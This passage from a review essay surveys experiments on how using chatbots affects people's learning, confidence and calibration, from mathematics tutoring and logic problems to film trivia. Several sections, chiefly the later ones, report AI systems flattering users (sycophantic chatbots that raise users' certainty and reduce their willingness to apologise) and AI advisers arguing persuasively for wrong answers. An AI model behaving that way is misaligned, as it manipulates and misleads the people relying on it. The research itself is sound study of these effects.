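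The ChatGPT users also reported learning less than the Google users did. If their advice is a fair measure of their knowledge, they were right. They may still have overestimated how much they knew, but the experiments provide no evidence that getting an easy answer made them overestimate how much they had learned.

Students in a high-school mathematics experiment were less perceptive. Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students in Turkey practise problems with either a chatbot based on GPT-4 or their usual materials, then take an exam without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who used it did 17% worse on the exam than those who hadn't. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training mathematics teachers, cites the result as a warning and adds that a version of the chatbot designed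 to support learning largely avoided the harm.

When asked afterwards, the students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Their good practice scores may have misled them, which would fit Koch's idea that people judge their ability by the work they produce, including the parts AI did for them. Melumad and Yun's participants had no such scores to go by.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch among undergraduates. Those who studied with ChatGPT reported being more engaged than students who used traditional methods, but scored lower on a test. This is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, because students can feel engaged without expecting to pass.

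### What people retain

Bastani and colleagues tested students soon after they had practised, so their result is about performance without the chatbot, not long-term memory. The economist Germán Reyes and co-authors randomly gave some college students access to AI for a writing assignment and found that those students did better later, when they no longer had it. Students with AI spent less of their time drafting and more reading and looking for information, and they enjoyed learning more.

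The delayed gains were larger among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text handed in better work at the time but lost that advantage without the AI. If the students chose how to use it, those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The pattern still fits the mathematics experiment, where students with unrestricted access could get the chatbot to do the work they were supposed to be practising.

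Reviews that combine many trials find gains on average. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of LLMs as personal learning aids, with 955 students. The LLMs raised scores on knowledge tests by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a fall of 0.81 standard deviations to a rise of 1.88, and the review rates the evidence as very low-certainty. *The calculator analogy* cites four other reviews from 2025 that also found generally positive effects on learning, and notes that long-term studies don't exist yet.

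Apart from Reyes's experiment, the best evidence of a lasting change comes from the conspiracy studies, where the benefit persisted for two months. But those participants only had to remain less convinced of one claim. That is probably easier than remembering how to solve an equation, because someone can forget every fact the chatbot gave them about the moon landing and still remember that their own evidence turned out to be weak.

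### Better informed than whom?

The claim that chatbots make people better informed is best supported when the alternative is not looking into a question at all. People who discuss a specific belief with a truthful chatbot hold more accurate views minutes later, and for conspiracy theories they still do after two months. Chatbots save time compared with web search, but it is unclear whether people learn more from them. People gave worse advice after using a chatbot than after searching the web, and their political knowledge improved by about the same amount with either.

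How much people gain while using a chatbot depends on whether they can get the right answer out of it. The medical trial found that people did not benefit from using models that knew most of the answers, whereas people seem to score higher with ChatGPT on logic problems, which they can copy into it word for word. If a chatbot does a student's practice for them, they may even do worse when later working alone than a student who never had one.

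## Experiments on assisted tasks: scores compared with self-estimates

Two teams have measured accuracy and confidence in people working with and without an LLM. The LLM made people more overconfident in one experiment, but in the other, people with an LLM were no more overconfident than people without one.

### Seeing a model's answer

After testing how sure models are of their own answers, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment on how people respond to those answers. The questions again asked whether a statement was true, such as whether the writer Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami. The main analysis covers 1,161 people, who each answered ten questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could then revise both their answers and their estimates.

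The team randomly divided participants into three groups. A control group saw only their own first answer before revising. A second group also saw a model's answer, with no explanation. A third group saw the model's answer and the model's estimate of the chance that it was right. For each question, a program picked the model at random from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

The payment scheme rewarded honest ratings. For one randomly chosen question, the computer drew a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the person's stated confidence *c*, they won a prize if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won the prize with a probability equal to the number. Someone whose true chance of being right is *p* wins with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*²)/2, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time has a 74.5% chance of winning if they state 70%, and a 72.5%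 chance if they state 90%.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| Saw the model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Saw its answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The control group hardly changed, so a second look at a question doesn't by itself make people much surer. Relative to that group, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 points and overconfidence by 4.2 points. Seeing the model's confidence too raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6.

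The difference in accuracy between the two groups with AI could easily be chance, but the difference in overconfidence probably isn't. On this pool of questions, the three models' stated confidence averaged about 92% and their accuracy about 70%, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Similarly, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with high confidence, even if it was wrong, and that miscalibrated confidence scores improved people's accuracy by only about 2%.

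Because the experiment randomly assigned who saw the models' answers, it supports the strongest version of the claim, that AI causes the extra overconfidence. Participants read no fluent prose or reasoning, so neither can explain that overconfidence. They may have overestimated the models' accuracy. They may also have treated agreement with the models as stronger evidence than it was, since the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong as people did.

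Participants were still better off by the Brier score. If everyone had reported their group's average confidence for every answer, the expected score would have improved from 0.235 to 0.222 for those who saw only the model's answer. For those who also saw the model's confidence, it would have improved about half as much, from 0.238 to 0.232.

The first answers may not have been a fair baseline, though. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were no faster than the others on the first question, but over the ten questions they gave their first answers more quickly. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, and careless first answers make the later improvement look bigger. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem. People who saw only the model's answer were 3.8 points more accurate than the control group and 4.7 points more overconfident. Those who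 also saw its confidence were 4.7 points more accurate than the control group and 10.6 points more overconfident.

### Which answers changed

Almost all of the change in accuracy and overconfidence came from answers people had been unsure of. When a person's first confidence was below the median, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. Seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. This pattern fits earlier research, reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), in which people who were confident in their own knowledge made less use of AI advice.

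For the unsure answers, the effect depended heavily on the model's confidence, even when people couldn't see it. When the model's confidence was above 90%, its answer raised accuracy by 15 points and overconfidence by less than a point. When its confidence was lower, its answer reduced accuracy by about 4 points and raised overconfidence by 19.

The models were right about 77% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, which is no better than chance. People who had no way to tell the two kinds of answer apart seem to have trusted both. Their trust was about right for the good answers and far too high for the bad ones, so most of the overconfidence came from failing to distinguish between them.

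Seeing the model's confidence didn't warn people about the bad answers. When both the person and the model were relatively unsure, people who saw the model's confidence became 23 points more overconfident. A model counted as unsure at any confidence up to 90%, and a person who reads that a model is 85% sure is unlikely to suspect that it is guessing.

The experiment had no group that got the same answers from another source, so the effect may not be specific to LLMs. Participants also couldn't ask the model a follow-up question or look anything up.

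### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) let people talk to the model. The manuscript dates from January 2025, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published it that October. It adds a second study to the one the team released in 2024.

In Study 1, 246 participants each worked on 20 law school admission problems. In a typical problem, they read a short argument, such as one about whether lie detectors are worthless, and chose which of five statements it implied. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside the problem, with a button for copying the problem into the chat, and participants had to send at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

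On average, participants using AI got 12.98 right and estimated 16.50. Nobody in the study got more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. The comparison group, an earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI, averaged 9.45 right. Using a statistical model of self-assessment, Fernandes and colleagues estimated that the AI users' bias was about twice that of the comparison group.

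Most of the overestimate was there before participants had solved any problems. They predicted beforehand that they would get an average of 15.96 of the 20 problems right with AI. After doing all 20, they raised their average estimate by only half a point, though the evidence from doing the problems should have lowered it.

People also overrated ChatGPT. After the task, they estimated that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems alone, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 trial runs. A few people must have entered impossible numbers, because the estimates vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 can, but estimates were just as high in groups where the spread looks normal. The gap between ChatGPT's believed accuracy of 89% and its actual accuracy of 68% is enough to explain people's estimates of their own scores.

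Participants also overestimated how well they would have done alone. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than the earlier sample solved. Overrating ChatGPT would not explain this error.

### What happened with a proper comparison group

Study 2 had its own no-AI group. The team offered all participants extra money for accurately estimating their scores, in case people in Study 1 hadn't tried hard enough to do so. The analysis covers 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without.

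| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated right | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

AI users were overconfident, but no more so than people working alone. They solved 3.6 more problems than that group, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 higher. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well. In the statistical model, there was no clear difference in bias, and the probability that the AI users' bias was larger was 18%.

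The study is large enough to rule out a big effect on these estimates. The published test statistics imply that AI reduced overestimation by 0.1 problems, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 0.9 to an increase of about 0.7. An increase of 0.7 problems out of 20 is 3.5 percentage points, somewhat less than the smaller effect Sun and colleagues found.

Study 2 therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims, that people who use AI are overconfident. Aalto University's announcement covers both studies and mentions that some participants worked without AI, but leaves out that those participants overestimated their scores as much as the AI users did.

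The comparison has two weaknesses. The team split the sample into two groups, but the manuscript doesn't specify whether the assignment was random. The team also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, compared with 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rushed were especially bad at judging their scores, excluding them made the no-AI group look better calibrated than it was.

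The two studies disagree because the people without AI estimated their scores differently. AI users overestimated by similar amounts, 3.5 problems in Study 1 and 3.8 in Study 2. But the statistical model found more than three times as much bias in people without AI in Study 2 (0.75) as in the earlier sample (0.23). The two no-AI samples solved nearly the same number of problems, so they differed mainly in how well they thought they had done. Only the new sample had a financial incentive to estimate accurately, but that should have made its estimates more accurate. The doubling of bias in Study 1 therefore depended on which people without AI the AI users were compared with.

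### The missing Dunning-Kruger effect

In the earlier sample, weak performers overestimated themselves the most, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts. Fernandes and colleagues report that this pattern disappeared among AI users. Knowing how their statistical model works helps in interpreting this result.

In the model, each person has a skill level θ and gets each problem right with probability Φ(θ). Φ comes from the normal curve and turns any number into a probability, so a skill of 0 becomes 50% and a skill of 1 becomes 84%. The share of problems a person believes they got right is Φ((θ + *b*)/σ). A positive bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ reflects how little people know about their own performance. A σ above 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, which raises the estimates of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones.

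For the earlier sample, *b* was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For the AI users in Study 1, *b* was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Putting these values into the formula gives the following estimates.

| Problems right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers slightly underestimate theirs. With AI, everyone overestimates by between two and three and a half problems, and weak performers are no more realistic than they were without it.

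In the raw figures, low scorers with AI still overestimated more than high scorers. The lowest group in Study 1 averaged 10.8 right and estimated 15.3, while those who got 16 right estimated 17.7. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a person with 16 right can overestimate by at most 4. The noise estimates for the groups with and without AI were also closer together in Study 2, at 1.13 and 1.53, and their margins of error overlapped.

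People's performance also varied less with AI, so they had less difference to notice. More than half of the participants in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply, so much of the difference between their scores may have depended on which answers ChatGPT happened to give. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did.

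### AI literacy

Participants rated their own knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlation was weak (0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2), so self-rated technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. This is the evidence for a claim in Aalto University's announcement by Robin Welsch, who worked on the study, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

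The result appeared twice, and people who claimed more technical understanding got no more problems right. In Study 2 their confidence was also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the questionnaire measures what people say they know. People who tend to rate themselves highly will do so on both the questionnaire and the logic problems, even if knowledge of AI doesn't make them overconfident. The team could have checked this by also giving the questionnaire to the no-AI group, to see whether self-described AI experts overestimate themselves when working alone, but it gave it only to AI users. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on using AI and on appraising it critically, had even weaker links to overestimation.

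### Diagnoses

AI can also worsen calibration by making people too unsure. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different kinds of AI support, some of which took over part of the remembering and some part of the judgment. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand part of a mental task to an outside aid.

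People working without support were the best calibrated. Those who offloaded only judgment became overconfident, but those who offloaded both memory and judgment became underconfident. This supports the claim that AI can make people less well calibrated, but not that it always makes them overconfident.

One possible explanation is that people who still have to keep track of the facts of a case feel they have done the work, and take credit for a judgment that was partly the AI's. People who have also left the facts to the AI may feel they have little basis for confidence, even when the answer is good. The experiment doesn't establish this, but asking people how much of the decision was their own could test it.

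If this explanation is right, underconfidence should be common when a chatbot does an entire task. The logic problems don't fit that prediction well, because most participants pasted in the whole problem and were still overconfident. Perhaps reading the problem and picking an option was enough to make them feel involved.

### Forecasts

Forecasting can test both accuracy and calibration, because a Brier score rewards both. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people one of two LLM assistants, which they could consult as much or as little as they liked while answering six forecasting questions. The team designed one assistant to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often events of a given kind usually happen).

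According to the preprint *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), both assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with a control group. Without one question that had an unusually large influence on the results, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. So a badly calibrated adviser can still leave people better informed.

The control group also had an LLM, a less advanced one that gave no numerical predictions, so the experiment compares better and worse assistants and doesn't measure how people would have done without one. An improvement in accuracy, or even in Brier score, isn't enough to tell whether people knew how far to trust their forecasts.

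AI forecasters have since become much better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an LLM system that matched superforecasters on a standard benchmark, partly by statistically correcting the model's miscalibrated probabilities. A person who copied its forecasts would be as well calibrated as the system. An experiment with such a system as the assistant could test whether people who adjust its forecasts do better or worse than that.

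### Why the results differ

Sun and colleagues found that AI made people more overconfident, while the second study by Fernandes and colleagues found no difference. This is the clearest disagreement among the experiments. The table puts their final figures on the same scale. For the logic problems, it shows both the single estimate people gave at the end and a rough average of their ratings after each answer.

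| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, alone | 65.2% | 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Yes-or-no questions, model's answer | 69.0% | 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Yes-or-no questions, answer and confidence | 69.9% | 84.5% | 14.6 points |
| Logic problems, alone (single estimate) | 48.6% | 68.1% | 19.5 points |
| Logic problems, ChatGPT (single estimate) | 66.6% | 85.7% | 19.1 points |
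| Logic problems, alone (ratings) | 48.6% | 75.2% | 26.7 points |
| Logic problems, ChatGPT (ratings) | 66.6% | 84.8% | 18.3 points |

In both experiments, people with AI were right a little over two-thirds of the time and mostly about 80% to 85% sure. Without AI, people were nearly calibrated on the yes-or-no questions, so AI could make their calibration much worse, but they were already overconfident by about 20 points on the logic problems.

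This may be partly because people notice that they don't know a fact more easily than they notice a flaw in an argument. Someone who has never heard of Richard Brautigan knows that they are guessing. In a separate group that answered the yes-or-no questions without AI, people most often gave their answer a 50% chance of being right. But a wrong answer to a logic problem can follow from reasoning that feels sound. If so, the model's answers took away people's awareness that they were guessing on the yes-or-no questions, while people doing the logic problems had little of that awareness to begin with.

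The same explanation would cover the diagnostic decisions, where people were well calibrated unaided but less so with AI. It would also fit the conspiracy theorists who became less overconfident after talking to a chatbot, since they had started out very sure of claims that were mostly false. Similarly, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people predicted fairly well how long tasks would take them unaided but underestimated how long they would take with AI.

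People tend to be less overconfident on easier tasks, and ChatGPT made the logic problems much easier. If nothing else had changed, the AI users' overestimates should have shrunk. They stayed the same, so AI may have added some overconfidence that offset the expected decrease.

The statistical model for Study 2 provides weak evidence of this. It predicts that a person who solved 13.3 problems alone would estimate about 15.6, while an AI user with the same score would estimate about 16.5. But someone who can solve 13 of these problems alone reasons better than most people, and may judge their own work better for that reason. A fairer test would give the no-AI group problems easy enough that they scored as well as the AI users, and then compare the two groups' estimates.

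The top of the scale also limits how overconfident AI users can appear. In Study 2, a typical AI user could have overestimated their score by at most 6.7 problems, compared with 10.3 for a typical unaided person. The statistical model partly corrects for this limit by treating an estimate of 20 as "20 or more", and there was still no clear difference in bias.

Accounting for how researchers asked about confidence makes the disagreement larger. Sun and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. When the logic problems are scored in a similar way, AI users are about 8 points *less* overconfident than people working alone. The slider in the logic study ran from "unsure" to "certain" rather than showing probabilities, so the exact figures mean little, but both groups used the same slider. Unaided people's ratings of individual answers implied about 15 correct, but at the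 end they estimated 13.6. AI users' ratings and final estimates were almost identical, at about 17. Thinking back over the whole test apparently made unaided people more modest, but not AI users.

The experiments also differed in how people got the AI's help. On the yes-or-no questions, people committed to an answer before seeing the model's, while on the logic problems they had ChatGPT from the start and had to use it. *Harder Than You Think* linked delayed help to better calibration, which suggests that the delay should have protected the people answering yes-or-no questions, yet they were the ones AI made more overconfident.

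In ordinary life people decide whether to use an AI, but neither experiment gave participants that choice. A person who consults a chatbot only when stuck would resemble the unsure participants who saw a model's answer, and those participants gained the most accuracy and the most overconfidence. A person who uses it for everything would also get help with questions they could have answered alone, and on those questions the model's answer made little difference to accuracy or overconfidence.

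All of these experiments used models that are now old. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20 logic problems, so someone who copied its answers and still estimated their score at 17 would be underestimating it.

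## Experiments that control what the AI says: wrong answers and agreement

When a chatbot is usually right, it makes sense to follow it and to feel surer afterwards, so justified confidence and blind trust look the same until the chatbot makes a mistake. To tell them apart, some researchers decide in advance what the chatbot will say. If people's confidence depends on how good the help is, it should be lower when the help is wrong. Other researchers vary how much the chatbot agrees with the user.

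### Reasoning problems with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant worked on seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

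Participants could choose whether to use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which appeared beside the problems. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the problems right. Another 238 had access to it and got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

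Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the task as a whole. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one, and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system that can replace either. They add that surrender can be rational, since the third system may be better than the other two.

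Their experiments can't show how much scrutiny people gave the answers, though. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But that would include someone who checked the explanation for a minute and was fooled by it, or someone who had already thought of the tempting wrong answer and opened the chatbot to confirm it. The second case must have been fairly common, because people without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong.

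Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people saw them on only 53% of the problems concerned. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, then in roughly 27% of the cases where they consulted it, bad advice made them miss a problem they would otherwise have got right (14.3 ÷ 0.53). This is a serious effect, but much smaller than the share of people who gave the wrong answer after reading it (80%).

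People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how much they had just relied on the chatbot.

### Did confidence rise more than accuracy?

People with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers overall, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident than those who got fewer.

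In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each of the seven problems, and each person solved one without the chatbot. The table is based on the assumption that exactly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no chatbot | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| First experiment, chatbot | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
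| Third experiment, no chatbot | 52.7% | 77.5% | 24.8 points |
| Third experiment, chatbot | 56.1% | 82.2% | 26.1 points |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly more accurate, because they were right no more than half the time on their own. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy in both experiments, as the claim about LLMs predicts. But the published margins of error suggest that chance could just about explain the 6-point rise in overconfidence in the first experiment, and could easily explain the 1-point rise in the third.

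The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how a more accurate chatbot would affect overconfidence. In the first experiment, if the chatbot is wrong on a share *e* of the problems, people's accuracy is 71.0 − 39.5*e*. If their confidence stays at 77.0, they are overconfident by 6.0 + 39.5*e* points. People working alone are overconfident by 19.5 points, so the chatbot makes people more overconfident only if it is wrong on more than about 34% of the problems. If it were always right, it would cut their overconfidence by about two-thirds. Allowing for the small, uncertain drop in confidence among people who got more wrong answers lowers the threshold to about 30%. The figures from the third experiment give a threshold of about 46%.

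These thresholds apply to problems on which people start out very overconfident, as they do on the law school logic problems, so an accurate AI can reduce their overconfidence a lot.

Even if chatbots made fewer errors, people would still need to tell good answers from bad ones. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but their accuracy was 74.4% when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. They were therefore overconfident by about 8 points when it was right and 44 when it was wrong. Their confidence ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being right. But people evidently had little sense of when the chatbot was misleading them, and they might be just as unaware if the errors were rare.

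### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem, and running out of time counted as a mistake. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a problem people attempted without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% when they had it. People who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often with a time limit (72%) and without one (75%).

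Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure. When the chatbot was right, time pressure lowered accuracy by 9 points among people who used it at least twice, compared with 17 points among people who hardly used it. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The pooled data, which don't depend on that choice, show no sign of protection, since time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right.

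In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. When the chatbot was wrong, these people rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

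People given payment and feedback still got only 45.5% of problems right when the chatbot was wrong, up from 30.7% without them. On the problem without the chatbot, their accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the others. Payment and feedback helped at least as much where there was no advice to reject, which suggests that people were mainly thinking harder about the problems. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Feedback may have mattered, since Jones and colleagues found that people learned which AI to trust only when they saw the correct answers.

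### Film questions and "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants who, unlike Shaw and Nave's, could suspend judgment instead of answering. Everyone saw the same six film questions, and some people could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that nearly always answered those questions incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions and people with AI on 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with prerecorded answers. In the repeat, the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

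The later experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants won or lost ten cents on each question they chose to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
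| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (unasked), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (unasked), paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When there were no payments, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, averaged over the three experiments. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so wrong answers from the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as some blanks.

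People in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each question. In the unpaid groups, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with AI. If we read the ratings as percent chances of being correct, people were overconfident by 2 percentage points without AI and 66 with AI. In the paid groups, they were overconfident by 4 points without AI and 56 with AI.

The low confidence without AI includes ratings that people gave after writing "I don't know", but this hardly affects the comparison. Even if all of those ratings were zero, people without AI would have been about 36% confident in the answers they gave, and 33% of those answers were right, which is close to perfect calibration.

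The team's marking probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. For the question about what vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as right, so someone without AI could get credit for a safe guess, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" got none. Guessing a turtle's colour was also fairly easy, because "green", "brown" and "blue" were all accepted. Two of the AI's 18 recorded replies, a green turtle and a white football kit, contained acceptable answers. A person who copied every reply would therefore have been right about 11% of the time, much like the unpaid groups with AI. None of this affects the finding that people stopped saying "I don't know".

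### What the payments changed

Where payments had an effect, they raised the share of "I don't know" answers by roughly similar amounts with and without AI. In Study 3, for example, the share rose by 6 points with AI and 9 points without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected payments to make people suspend judgment more often, but the smaller increase they predicted for people with AI was not confirmed in any of the three experiments.

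Whether AI weakened the effect of payments depends partly on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a relative change. In Study 3, payments raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 6 points among people with AI and by 9 points among people without it. But the 6-point rise more than quadrupled the share, which had been almost zero, while the 9-point rise increased it by less than a third.

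Payments also made people ask for the AI's advice less often. In Study 3, they requested it on average for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. But under the payment rule, the average person with AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without AI.

People without AI weren't always cautious enough either. When paid, they were right on 45% of the questions they attempted in Study 3, so they would have done slightly better on average by leaving those questions blank. People with AI were right on 17% of the questions they attempted.

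Asking people about their confidence may discourage them from saying "I don't know". People without AI suspended judgment less often in Study 2, the only experiment with confidence ratings, than in the other experiments. The team suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing and dropped them from the later experiments. As a result, only Study 2 measured the AI's effect on confidence, and no experiment measured it for answers that people hadn't asked for.

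Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stopped saying "I don't know": they trusted the AI, having an answer ready made it feel easier to commit to one, or the AI's fluent wording stopped them from noticing their own doubt. The experiments don't separate these explanations, though telling people how often the AI is right about such questions would test the first.

### When the AI argues

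In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI challenged a correct answer that the participant had been 95% sure of. It persuaded 42% of people when it argued for a wrong answer in a conversation, but only 17% when it just stated that the wrong answer was correct. The argument may not explain the whole difference, because people who saw the bare answer knew it came from "an experimental AI assistant", while the others knew only that they were talking to an adviser.

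The effect of disagreement on confidence depended heavily on how sure people were to begin with. In the team's first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had been especially unsure about. The AI always disagreed with them and was right about half the time. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treat zero confidence as a coin toss, so the average participant went from believing they had a 60% chance of being right to believing they had an 88% chance. On that reading, overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 41.

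Part of this rise might have happened without the AI. If researchers pick out someone's least confident answer and ask about it again, the second rating will tend to be higher. No group rated the question twice without a conversation, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a 55-point rise.

The fourth experiment instead used questions that people had answered with 90% confidence but got wrong half the time. Again the adviser always disagreed. This time confidence fell to 78% and accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. On the same reading of the scale, overconfidence fell from 45 points to 28, so people became both better informed and better calibrated. Confidence would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the questions were selected for people's most confident answers.

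About half of the advisers in that experiment were other participants, given the same instructions to persuade. Based on the published rates of persuasion, people who talked to a human ended up right about 66% of the time, and people who talked to GPT-5 about 58%. The AI argued better than humans for true answers, but much better for false ones. Chance could explain the difference between these effects, so it is only weak evidence that disagreement from a person is more useful than disagreement from an AI.

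### When the AI agrees

A chatbot can also inflate people's confidence by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people talked to chatbots in three experiments covering four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

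The experiments show that agreement raises certainty, but not that it worsens calibration, despite the word "overconfidence" in the paper's title. Political attitudes often have no correct answer to check someone's certainty against. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. If those ratings were too high, they showed overplacement, not excessive certainty about an answer.

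People became more certain because the chatbots presented facts on only one side. Validating users mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot that doesn't validate users could therefore still make them too sure, as the formal models of sycophancy also imply.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied quarrels between people and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the paper's 2025 preprint, participants read about a dispute and saw either a reply that took their side or one that matched what most people thought. In another, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

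According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. Popular opinion gives some reason to think the extra conviction was misplaced, though it is an imperfect standard for who is right in a quarrel. Because the study compared two kinds of AI, it doesn't show how sure people would have been if they had consulted no one.

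### Ordinary chatbots and extra sycophancy

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include decisions made without AI. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as estimating a tax bill or choosing how much money to give a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without AI, to talk first with a chatbot given ordinary instructions, or to talk first with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

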